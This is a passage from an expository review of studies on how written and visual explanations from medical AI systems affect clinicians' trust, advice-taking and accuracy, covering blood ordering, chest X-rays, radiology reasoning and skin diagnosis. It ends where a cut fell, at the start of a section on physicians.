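Whether hedging improves a doctor's decisions depends on where the hedges go, as an invented example shows. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A doctor follows 80% of its plain answers and 50% of its hedged ones, and can't otherwise tell right from wrong. The model might hedge every answer, or only the ones it has reason to doubt, which here are 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 10 of the 70 right ones:

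| | No hedges | Every answer hedged | Doubtful answers hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 56 | 35 | 53 |
| Wrong answers followed | 24 | 15 | 18 |
| Doctor's correct decisions | 62 | 50 | 65 |

Hedging every answer helps the doctor avoid nine wrong answers but makes her lose 21 right ones, while hedging selectively helps her avoid six wrong answers and lose only three right ones. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, similarly distinguishes appropriate expressions of uncertainty from hedging, which it treats as a way to evade commitment. A standard disclaimer on every explanation is closer to hedging in that sense, and readers would probably learn to ignore it.

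*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on the confidence that medical image models express, argues that an advisory model should make recommendations only when sufficiently confident. Clinicians have to verify every suggestion, and a confident wrong one may bias them or take extra work to rule out. But staying silent also has a drawback if the model withholds answers that would have been right.

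Both approaches require a model whose stated confidence reflects its chance of being wrong. A model's text and its answer may also disagree. In one example from the paper, a model had to choose among four eye conditions. It wrote that a photograph of a retina showed no obvious signs of any of them, then chose optic neuritis. The correct answer was proliferative diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A doctor shown only the model's answer would not have known that it had reported no obvious signs of optic neuritis.

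## Trust and acceptance: what clinicians say and how far they move

Researchers can test whether an explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept a prediction by asking them how much they trust the system, or by recording a decision before and after the advice appears and measuring the change. The two methods can produce different results for the same explanation. Neither shows on its own whether the clinician was right to accept the advice.

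### Asking about trust and measuring movement

The wording of trust questions varies widely. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the items that researchers have used. Some are direct, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" Others include a reason for the trust, such as "I trust the system as it provides interpretations of the results". A doctor who trusts the system because a colleague recommended it can't answer that item well. Another item is about whether the application enhances the respondent's trust, which is hard to judge for anyone who has used the system only with its explanations.

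The usual measure of movement is weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation. The system recommends 6, and she changes her order to 5. She has moved 3 of the 4 units towards the advice, so its weight is 0.75. Other decisions would give other values:

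| Initial order | Advice | Final order | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 (advice ignored) |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 (advice adopted) |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | −0.25 (moved away) |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Undefined |

In the last row, the surgeon already agrees with the system, so the formula divides zero by zero. The measure therefore covers only cases in which the two disagree at first. Some researchers ignore the direction of the change, which turns the −0.25 in the fourth row into +0.25 and counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it.

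Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, used both kinds of measure. They asked 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors, to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future. Participants saw only the system's suggestion for one patient. For a second, similar patient, they also saw an explanation that coloured the relevant conditions in the patient's history and summarised them in a few sentences.

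The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, so at least half of the participants didn't change their estimates when they saw only the suggestion. The system predicted either a heart attack or none, and the researchers treated a prediction of a heart attack as 100%. If the system predicted a heart attack and explained why, a nurse who first estimated a 40% chance and gave the advice the median weight would have moved to about 59%.

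In the questionnaires, however, stated trust was almost the same for the two displays (p = 0.881), and the explanation did not detectably change participants' confidence in their estimates. Many participants disliked the explanation, and one doctor wrote that deciding had become "a lengthy and arduous process". The explanation seems to have influenced participants without increasing the trust they reported in the system.

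In this experiment, the researchers used only patients for whom the system had correctly predicted a heart attack, so moving towards the advice was always an improvement. They could not tell whether the same explanation would have moved people just as far towards a false alarm. The written summary never appeared without the colours, so either could have caused the effect.

Adding an explanation doesn't always make AI advice more influential. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with simple feature scores. The AI suggestion strongly influenced their prescriptions, but adding the scores did not increase that influence. The doctors'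 ratings of the explanation's usefulness also did not correlate with whether it affected what they prescribed.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Panigutti and colleagues. The intensive care doctors already moved a good deal in response to the suggestion alone, which left less for an explanation to add. They also saw no written summary. But in both experiments, what clinicians said about an explanation didn't match what they did after seeing it.

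### Ordering blood before surgery

The most direct evidence about adding text comes from *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made each decision before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP scores, or a result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. Each version covered six short patient cases. The researchers varied the order of the versions so that practice or tiredness would not favour one of them.

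| Average score | Result only | Result + SHAP | Result + SHAP + clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every score rose at each step. A surgeon who planned to order 2 units, then received advice to order 6 and gave it the average weight, would order 4 units after seeing the result alone, about 4.4 with SHAP added and about 4.9 with the clinical explanation as well. The extra material didn't make the system seem more complicated. On a five-point scale, participants' agreement that it was "unnecessarily complex" stayed just below 2 in all three versions. Their wish to use it frequently rose from 2.97 to 3.63 and then to 4.08.

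The satisfaction scores exaggerate the benefit of having an explanation, because participants who saw only a result had no explanation to be satisfied with. The comparison between the second and third versions is fairer, and the text still added about five points in that comparison.

Stated trust and movement were correlated across the experiment, but one group reported more trust without clearly moving further. The 20 participants from surgical departments reported a clear rise in trust, from 25.1 with the result only to 30.9 with the full explanation. Their weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.670). The 14 participants from emergency departments reported a similar rise in trust, from 24.5 to 31.4, and their weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are too small to establish that surgeons are harder to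 move, but the trust scores alone would not have revealed the difference in weight of advice.

Seniority also seemed to matter. The 11 faculty members started with the lowest weight of advice, 0.34, and rose to 0.73. The nine fellows (doctors in specialist training) started at 0.61 and rose only to 0.77. As with the intensive care doctors, an explanation may add most when the advice alone has had little effect, though these groups are too small to confirm this.

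### Was it the text?

The experiment didn't test whether clinicians respond better to sentences than to SHAP charts, because the text never appeared without the SHAP scores. The third version differed from the second in at least three ways: it used sentences, gave participants more to read, and added clinical meaning that the scores lacked. Any of these could have produced the increase, alone or in combination.

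Separating them would take further versions:

| Version | What a comparison with the SHAP version would show |
|---|---|
| The SHAP scores as plain sentences, with no medical reasons | The effect of using sentences |
| SHAP scores plus an equally long text with no useful clinical content | The effect of having more to read |
| SHAP scores with brief clinical notes on the chart | The effect of clinical meaning with little prose |
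| The clinical explanation alone | Whether the text works better in place of the scores |

In the cancer risk experiment by Rago and colleagues, members of the public said they understood the same scores better as text than as a chart, but medical students rated the two almost equally. Changing the scores into sentences may therefore be a poor explanation for the surgeons' and physicians' results. Clinical meaning seems a more likely explanation, since clinicians can't tell from a raw SHAP score why a low blood count before an operation matters, but the experiment gives no direct evidence for that.

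Participants could probably also tell which version was the most complete. Someone who has used all three may rate the fullest one higher because the researchers have obviously put the most work into it. Changing the order of the versions doesn't remove this problem. It matters more for the ratings than for the blood orders, although a participant who wants to be helpful might also move their orders further towards the advice.

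None of the four scores measures whether the final order was right for the patient. The surgeon changed her order from 2 units to 5. If her patient needs 3 units, the advice made her decision worse, because she went from one unit too few to two too many. If the patient needs 6, the same change is a large improvement. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. A higher average also does not show that the explanation helped clinicians tell right advice from wrong. Showing that would require comparing how far they move towards right advice with how far they move towards wrong advice, as experiments with chest X-rays have done.

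### A model that reads hospital notes

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked clinicians to compare a written explanation with three alternatives. Their model reads the notes made when a patient enters intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The 32 participants, 78% of whom were nurses, saw an example of each type of explanation:

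- LIME removes words from the note, records how the prediction changes, and highlights the words that mattered most.
- Attention highlights mark the words to which the model's internal weights gave the most emphasis.
- Similar patient retrieval shows three earlier patients with similar notes and the same outcome as the one predicted.
- The written explanation comes from GPT-4, which received the note and the prediction and gave three reasons for the predicted outcome and three against it.

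Fifteen participants preferred the written explanation, and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first. Eighteen participants agreed that the written explanation increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. Increasing trust was the goal that the four methods met least well, though more participants said that the written explanation and the similar patients increased their trust than said so of either kind of highlighting.

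The written explanation was also the only one that nobody rated as hard to understand or unreasonable. Of the participants who preferred it, 67% thought it would save considerable or significant time, compared with 75% of those who preferred LIME. One participant said the highlights saved time, which clinicians need, but the text gave more in-depth reasoning when there was time to read it.

Fifteen participants described the written explanation as accurate, a category Hou and Wang used for comments that an explanation matched clinicians' expectations and ways of thinking. The category therefore measures plausibility. GPT-4 had no access to the predictive model's calculations, so it could only give reasons why such a patient might live or die. The attention highlights came from inside the predictive model, and 21 participants complained that they were irrelevant. Some objected to highlights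 on words such as "of" and "with".

The strange highlights may have appeared because attention weights are a poor guide to what drives a prediction, in which case the complaints were about a flaw in the highlighting method. Or the model may have relied on uninformative words, in which case the highlights exposed a fault that GPT-4's sensible reasons would have hidden. The participants could not tell which was true, and sensible reasons would score well in a preference survey either way.

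The researchers had also checked beforehand that the examples contained no obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This was reasonable for a survey about formats, but it means the ratings don't cover the flawed explanations that a hospital using the system would also get.

Participants also could not judge from four examples how good the model was. It classified about 88% of its test patients correctly. A program that predicted survival for everyone would have been right about 90% of the time, because 8,797 of the 9,822 test patients survived. Such a program would be useless, since it would miss every death, whereas the model identified some. Still, the comparison matters a great deal for how far a nurse should trust a prediction, and nurses could not learn it from an explanation of a single patient's result. One participant asked for something closer to this, saying that confidence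 levels or percentages would make the system much more trustworthy.

### Eleven cardiologists out of twelve

Khalid and colleagues asked 12 practising cardiologists about CLARITY-AI 2.0, their system for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, in which a language model turns SHAP scores into a report. Eleven (91.7%) said it increased their trust. With only 12 people, the share among similar cardiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to almost 100%. Even unanimous agreement would not show that the extra trust was warranted.

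Trust is warranted if it matches how dependable the system is, which a rating doesn't measure. For example, CLARITY-AI 2.0's score for detecting abnormalities fell from 0.985 on its main set of heart recordings to 0.940 and 0.915 on two sets the researchers had kept aside to test it on unfamiliar data. A cardiologist whose patients resemble those in the set where it scored 0.915 has reason to trust it somewhat less. But the language model would write equally polished reports for these patients, because it describes the scores it receives and gets no information that the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

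The system also prints a "trust score", which could add to the confusion. It is one minus the estimated probability that somebody has tampered with the signal. A score of 0.98 means the recording is probably genuine, but it does not measure whether the system has interpreted the heartbeat correctly.

To find out whether an explanation produces warranted trust, researchers need at least two levels of dependability to compare. In this invented example, cardiologists rate their trust from 0 to 10 after using a system that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 70% of the time:

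| | Right 95% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 7 | 5 |
| With explanation A | 8 | 8 |
| With explanation B | 8 | 4 |

Explanation A makes the cardiologists trust both systems equally, so they can no longer tell the good one from the bad one. Explanation B helps them tell the two apart. A survey about the better system alone would show trust rising by one point with either explanation, so both would appear successful.

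A study of a single system can also provide the comparison if the researchers know which of the system's answers are wrong. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena interpreted heart tracings with and without a simulated AI system that offered a diagnosis and a written explanation. The researchers made 70% of the advice correct and asked about trust at the beginning and end, so they could judge any change in trust against a known error rate. A survey like that of Khalid and colleagues doesn't allow this.

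The order of the cases matters in such an experiment. The researchers made the advice and explanation correct in the first five cases to avoid causing unnecessary early distrust. A system that is right 70% of the time has only about a 17% chance of getting five independent cases in a row right. A participant who rated it after those five cases would reasonably trust it more than its overall accuracy justifies.

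The right level of trust also depends on the clinician. A resident who reads 60% of the tracings correctly on her own would probably do better by following a system that is right 70% of the time, but a specialist who reads 85% correctly would do worse by following it whenever it disagreed with her. If both said the explanation had increased their trust, a survey would record both answers as successes.

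Physicians can also rate an explanation highly and still accept wrong advice. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated the combination of a box around the abnormality and a written report above the other explanations for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. The survey also included false diagnoses, and 50% of participants trusted them across the explanation methods tested. The explanations may not have caused this mistake, since some participants might have believed the same diagnoses without any explanation.

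### What clinicians say would earn their trust

Clinicians don't necessarily put explanations first when asked what makes a system trustworthy. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust. They also trusted AI more with administrative tasks than with direct clinical decisions, whatever their experience. They still consistently asked for explanations, but as a tool for doing their own work.

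This ranking is sensible, because validation tests how often a system is right, while an explanation usually concerns one patient. But it may not describe how clinicians behave at the bedside, because the explanation is on the screen when a doctor makes her decision, while she may have read the validation study months ago or never. The heart attack experiment showed that people's accounts of their own trust can reveal little about how much an explanation influences them.

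A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink." Seven participants wanted explanations that fitted their own understanding of the patient, and another senior doctor preferred one method because it matched his or her existing beliefs. A good explanation should make a doctor rethink when she is wrong, but plausibility is a weak test of whether she is wrong, particularly if the software can write a plausible reason for any diagnosis. She is also likely to welcome an explanation that fits her existing view when she and the system have made the same mistake.

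Clinicians and patients may prefer different kinds of explanation. According to a news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on clinical scenarios found that physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual ones.

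For the 71-year-old woman with suspected pneumonia, a causal explanation might be that an infection has raised her C-reactive protein. A mechanistic one might add that fluid in the air sacs is keeping oxygen out of her blood. Both are claims about her illness that a doctor can check against her X-ray and blood results. A counterfactual explanation might be that the model's estimate would have been below 50% if her C-reactive protein had been normal. This is a claim about the model, but a patient could mistake it for a promise about treatment, as with the earlier statement about lowering cholesterol.

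## Chest X-ray studies: written explanations with right and wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues used chest X-rays and a model's real mistakes to test whether explanations make doctors accept wrong advice as well as right advice. The doctors accepted more wrong advice with a written explanation than with a saliency map. Text seems to have done better in a later experiment with experienced radiologists, but that experiment made a different comparison.

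### One model presented as four

Each of the 85 participants judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the model's advice alone, with a saliency map, with a written explanation, and with both. For each X-ray, they saw a short note about the patient and one suggested finding, such as pneumonia, and rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". In each set of 20, the suggestion was right 14 times and wrong six times.

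One classifier made all the suggestions, but participants believed they were using four different AI models, with different names and colours. The researchers showed each X-ray equally often with each display and randomised the order of the displays. A difference between displays therefore can't be due to easier X-rays or a more accurate model.

According to Kayser's thesis, about 39% of the readers were training to be radiologists, 28% were medical students, and most of the others were doctors who had recently qualified or were training in other fields. The researchers excluded practising radiologists and anyone who scored below 8 out of 12 on a short X-ray test. They wanted readers who knew enough to disagree with the model but would still consider its advice. The most accurate fifth of the readers earned double pay.

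Every suggestion from the model named a finding, so wrong advice was always a false alarm. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of written explanations when a model misses a disease. Participants also didn't record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some of those who accepted a false alarm might have made the same mistake without the advice.

### Four combinations of advice and explanation

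The three radiologists who rated the explanations' correctness also decided by majority vote whether each suggestion was right. When a suggestion was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out findings that would be relevant to that suggestion.

Kayser and colleagues split the explanations of each type into a higher-rated and a lower-rated half, which gave four cases:

| Case | Advice | Explanation | Example of the text |
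|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Rated low | For atelectasis: "Streaky opacities in the lung bases likely reflect atelectasis." |
| Misleading | Wrong | Rated high | For bleeding into the air sacs: a description of shadows near the centre of both lungs, with bleeding last in a list of four possible causes |
| Confusing | Right | Rated low | For aspiration: patchy shadows that "may reflect atelectasis", with aspiration or pneumonia as alternatives |
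| Convincing | Right | Rated high | For pneumonia: "Right lower lobe opacity is likely atelectasis, but pneumonia is a possibility." |

The researchers call an explanation insightful if its quality matches the advice, as in the revealing and convincing cases, and deceptive if it doesn't.

The pneumonia example is odd, because its text presents a different condition as more likely than the one the model suggested. Participants still did well on this X-ray. Some may have skimmed the text, while others may have thought "a possibility" was enough to answer "maybe present", which counted as accepting the suggestion.

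### More false alarms accepted

Over all the images, the display made no significant difference to accuracy. Differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. The figures below are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences in the skill of the readers and the difficulty of the images:

| Readers' accuracy | Advice only | Saliency map | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
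| All images | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Right advice | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Wrong advice | about 53% | about 53% | 46.4% | 53.7% |

When the advice was wrong, readers with text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than readers with both text and saliency maps, and 6.2 points less accurate than readers with saliency maps alone (both p < 0.05). Accepting every suggestion would have made readers right 70% of the time, which is more often than they were in any condition.

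Readers accepted 67.3% of all suggestions when they had text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other displays. More than half of this increase came from accepting wrong suggestions. Readers with text accepted right suggestions less than one percentage point more often than readers who saw only the advice, but accepted wrong suggestions more than six points more often. The gap between the two acceptance rates, a rough measure of how well readers told right advice from wrong, was about 27 points with advice alone and 21 points with text.

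The four cases help to explain why text did worse than saliency maps:

| Readers' accuracy | Advice only | Saliency map | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing (wrong advice, low rating) | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Misleading (wrong advice, high rating) | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Confusing (right advice, low rating) | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Convincing (right advice, high rating) | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |

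Poor saliency maps made readers more suspicious, which helped when the advice was wrong but hurt when it was right. One participant complained that the coloured area was often outside the lungs, even though the model was suggesting a lung disease. Readers can see that mistake easily, and it gives them good reason to doubt the suggestion. Poor text was less of a warning. In the revealing case, readers with text were slightly less accurate than readers with no explanation, although the atelectasis example shows that a poor sentence could sometimes expose an error.

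When the advice was right, the quality of the text seems to have made almost no difference. Readers with text were 7.4 points more accurate in the convincing case than in the confusing one, but the difference was 7.1 points for readers who saw no explanation, which suggests that the X-rays with better explanations were easier. The difference was 13.5 points with saliency maps and 16.9 with both text and maps.

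### What participants liked

Participants rated text highest on all five attributes in the final questionnaire, which asked about matters such as trust, transparency and whether they had learned something. They also ranked the four displays:

| | Average rank | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Both | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Advice only | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
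| Saliency map | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

Participants estimated that the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the two were equally accurate. If they had chosen a system based on these estimates, they would have picked the model with text, even though they accepted more false alarms when using it.

After each X-ray, participants also rated how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the advice was right. Text again received the highest ratings, but it averaged only 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint. Participants rated text higher when they agreed with the model (4.11 on average) than when they disagreed (3.17).

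Decisions took an average of 36.0 seconds with no explanation, 39.6 with a saliency map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both, although one participant liked being able to "rapidly decide whether I agreed" with the text. Participants may have spent some of the extra time on the question about usefulness, which they answered only when there was an explanation. They didn't spend significantly longer on explanations that the radiologists had rated as poor.

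### Was it "severe overreliance"?

Kayser and colleagues conclude that text leads to "severe overreliance". To see how large the average effect was, imagine 100 X-rays with right advice for 70 and wrong advice for 30:

| | Advice only | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 52 | 52 |
| False alarms accepted | 14 | 16 |

Adding text led readers to accept about two more false alarms per 100 X-rays. Readers who saw only the advice already accepted nearly half of the false alarms, so most of the over-reliance occurred without the text. With every display, only about a third of acceptances were rated "definitely present". The rest were rated "maybe present", which the instructions defined as a finding worth mentioning in the report even if the evidence was inconclusive. An unnecessary mention could lead to another scan, but it is less serious than a firm wrong diagnosis.

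The effect was larger in the misleading case, where the text describes the X-ray well but draws the wrong conclusion. Readers accepted 59% of these false alarms with text and 49% with advice alone. This is the strongest support for the word "severe", because doctors are least able to guard against wrong advice in this case. But the result depends on a small number of images, because the 24 X-rays with wrong advice covered both the misleading and the revealing cases.

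A hospital deciding whether to add text to a system that shows only predictions needs to know how text compares with advice alone. When the advice was wrong, text did more than six points worse than advice alone, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p between 0.05 and 0.1). The two significant differences were between text and displays that included a saliency map. The evidence that text is worse for catching false alarms is therefore stronger when it is compared with a map than when it is compared with no explanation.

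Kayser and colleagues also made many comparisons. Their charts of the four cases, and of the insightful and deceptive groups, allow 36 comparisons between pairs of displays. Even if the displays made no difference, about two of these would, on average, have p-values below 0.05 by chance. In an appendix, they apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. After this correction, none of the differences within the four cases, including the ten-point effect of misleading text, was significant at the usual level.

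The corrected charts don't include the overall gaps of 7.3 and 6.2 points for wrong advice, so it isn't clear whether these would hold after correction. The researchers registered their plan before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have picked out these results afterwards. Even so, "severe" is too strong for the average effect. There is moderate evidence that text alone made these readers somewhat worse at rejecting false alarms.

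### Why adding a saliency map helped only sometimes

The combination of text and saliency map produced the result that held up best after correction. When the explanations were insightful, readers who saw both were right 76.5% of the time. This was 7.1 percentage points better than with text alone, 6.3 better than with advice alone and 4.5 better than with saliency maps alone. The first two differences remained significant after the correction, but the third did not.

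With deceptive explanations, however, the combination did worse than advice alone (60.0% against 63.9%, p = 0.06 before correction). These losses offset the gains in the other group, so the combination's overall accuracy was 66.3%, close to the 67.0% for advice alone. The combination seems to have made readers respond more strongly to the quality of the explanation, which helps only if good explanations usually accompany right advice.

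A hospital can't choose to display only the insightful explanations, because it would need to know which advice was right. How often explanations are insightful depends on the hospital's AI system. Kayser and colleagues deliberately chose X-rays with a wide spread of explanation quality, so the mix of explanations in their experiment may differ from that in practice. If a system's explanations were usually visibly worse when its advice was wrong, these results would favour showing both text and a map.

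Some participants found the combination of map and text confusing. One described a map that highlighted one side of the chest while the text was about the other. Such a contradiction is annoying, but it could also lead a reader to look again. Using both took almost no longer than using text alone.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result for text in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They studied 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists wrote each diagnosis without a list of options.

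The paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 and dates the experiment to late November and early December 2025. These dates are probably wrong, because a preprint by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) already contained the same main results in March of that year.

The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The others saw text by the language model GPT-4, either as a short answer, as a differential diagnosis (five possible diagnoses with a reason for or against each) or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis:

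| | No AI | Short answer | Differential | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of text | – | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Model's accuracy | – | 75% | 65% for its first choice, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | – | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses followed | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
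| Wrong diagnoses followed | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The last two rows show ranges because the researchers reported correct and incorrect explanations separately. For the differential, these rows cover only the model's first choice.

Step-by-step reasoning was the only format that significantly improved on having no AI. It also beat the short answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the differential by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, says the reasoning particularly helped radiologists compare the AI's recommendation with their own knowledge.

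The figures support this explanation only in the comparison with the differential, whose readers followed most of the wrong diagnoses. In the comparison with the short answer, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with both formats.

The advantage over the short answer seems to have come from right advice instead. The reported percentages imply that radiologists followed about 92% of right diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with short answers. In 100 cases, the first group would get about 74 right by following the model (92% of the 80 it diagnosed correctly) and the second about 67 (89% of 75). This difference of seven cases is about as large as the whole measured advantage. More than half of the difference arose because the model was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

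Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the short answer (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were correct or all three were incorrect, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with short answers, but the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that the second check excludes cases in which the AI's support made a larger difference. It remains unclear how much the reasoning helped beyond providing better diagnoses.

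### Why the two experiments point in different directions

The results differ partly because the experiments used different control groups. Spitzer and colleagues' 12.2-point gain came from comparing an AI diagnosis and its reasoning with no AI. Kayser and colleagues' participants always had the AI's advice, so their experiment measured only what an explanation added. The nearest equivalent in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment is the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer.

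Even the short answer included reasons for its diagnosis. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had long been blind, and signs of cancer elsewhere. The short answer gave two paragraphs of reasons and concluded in a third that she had metastatic cancer, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma". The step-by-step version gave the correct diagnosis, metastatic melanoma of the eye, while the differential put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't list melanoma. The experiment therefore compared texts that differed in kind and often in diagnosis. Its results also don't support longer explanations in general, since the differential was the longest and helped least.

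The tasks differed too. Kayser and colleagues' readers were always told the suspected disease, and the text could only support it. The radiologists had to come up with a diagnosis, and those who hadn't thought of melanoma might recognise that it fitted once they saw it in the model's answer. They could also check much of the reasoning against the written case. In the melanoma example, most of the steps repeat facts from the description. One step, however, is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the description mentions only that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. A sentence about streaky opacities is harder to check, because the reader has to find them on the X-ray.

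Misleading text also has fewer chances to do harm when the model makes fewer errors. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, text raised clinicians' accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about 6.3 points when the advice was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, text would lower accuracy overall by about 1.4 points with a model that is right 70% of the time and by 0.7 points with one that is right 80% of the time. The gains and losses would cancel out at about 90%. GPT-4's higher accuracy in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment can therefore explain a smaller loss from text, but not a gain.

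The readers' skill probably mattered as well. Most of Kayser and colleagues' participants were still in training, and they accepted nearly half of the false alarms even without an explanation. The experienced radiologists followed only 25% to 31% of the wrong short answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to agree by chance with a suggested finding than to write down the same wrong diagnosis as a model. To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would need to give trainees and experienced radiologists the same cases and advice, with and without the written explanations.

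## How expertise and order of presentation change the effect

People with no medical knowledge might be easier to mislead than the trainees in the chest X-ray experiment, and experienced doctors might be harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues tested both groups, using reasons that GPT-4V wrote for a classifier's skin diagnoses. They also tested whether it matters if people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own.

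Their paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The detailed figures below come from the preprint. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia (DBMI), gives the same main results for lay people in the published version.

### Two tasks with skin photographs

The 623 lay people decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a nevus (a harmless mole). The 153 primary care physicians, who had six years of experience on average, had a harder task. They typed their three most likely diagnoses for a skin disease, as did 320 medical students. Everyone judged 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them for lay people and about 9.5 on average for physicians.

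Each participant saw the AI's prediction with the model's confidence alone, a saliency map, three similar images or a written explanation. In the human-first order, participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's help and then made a second diagnosis. In the AI-first order, they saw the help immediately and later reconsidered their diagnosis with the help hidden.

The four displays and two orders made eight groups, each with roughly 78 lay people but only about 19 physicians. Only the human-first groups made a diagnosis without help, so the before-and-after comparisons include only about half of the participants.

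### Lay people: larger gains and larger losses

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Text had the largest effect in both directions:

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right advice | Wrong advice | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

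Among lay people, results with a text explanation did not differ significantly from results with the prediction alone, either when the advice was right (p = 0.183) or when it was wrong (p = 0.108). However, the gap between right and wrong advice was significantly larger with text (34.5 points) than with the prediction alone (23.2 points; p = 0.032). Text therefore seems to have made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

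Text explanations did better overall because the AI was correct on about five in six photographs. If the effects stayed the same with a model that was right 70% of the time, text explanations would raise accuracy by about 3 points, and showing the prediction alone would raise it by about 1.6. With a model that was right half the time, text explanations would lower accuracy by about 4 points, and the prediction alone would lower it by 3. Text explanations would stop helping if the model's accuracy fell to about 61%.

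Lay people also seem to have paid little attention to the quality of the text. Using ratings from three dermatologists, Xu and colleagues compared the displays when the advice was right but the explanation was poor. Poor text raised accuracy by about 11 points more than a poor saliency map and about 9 points more than poorly chosen similar images. This did no harm, because the advice was right, but it suggests lay people didn't treat weak reasons as a warning. When the advice was wrong, text also weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

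Almost all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles (nevi). Across the four displays, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on nevi but by only 0.5 points on melanomas (p = 0.553). The AI mainly stopped people from mistaking moles for cancer, which could prevent unnecessary visits to a doctor. Missing a melanoma is a far more dangerous mistake, but an overall accuracy score counts the two equally.

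### Physicians: the smallest gain with text

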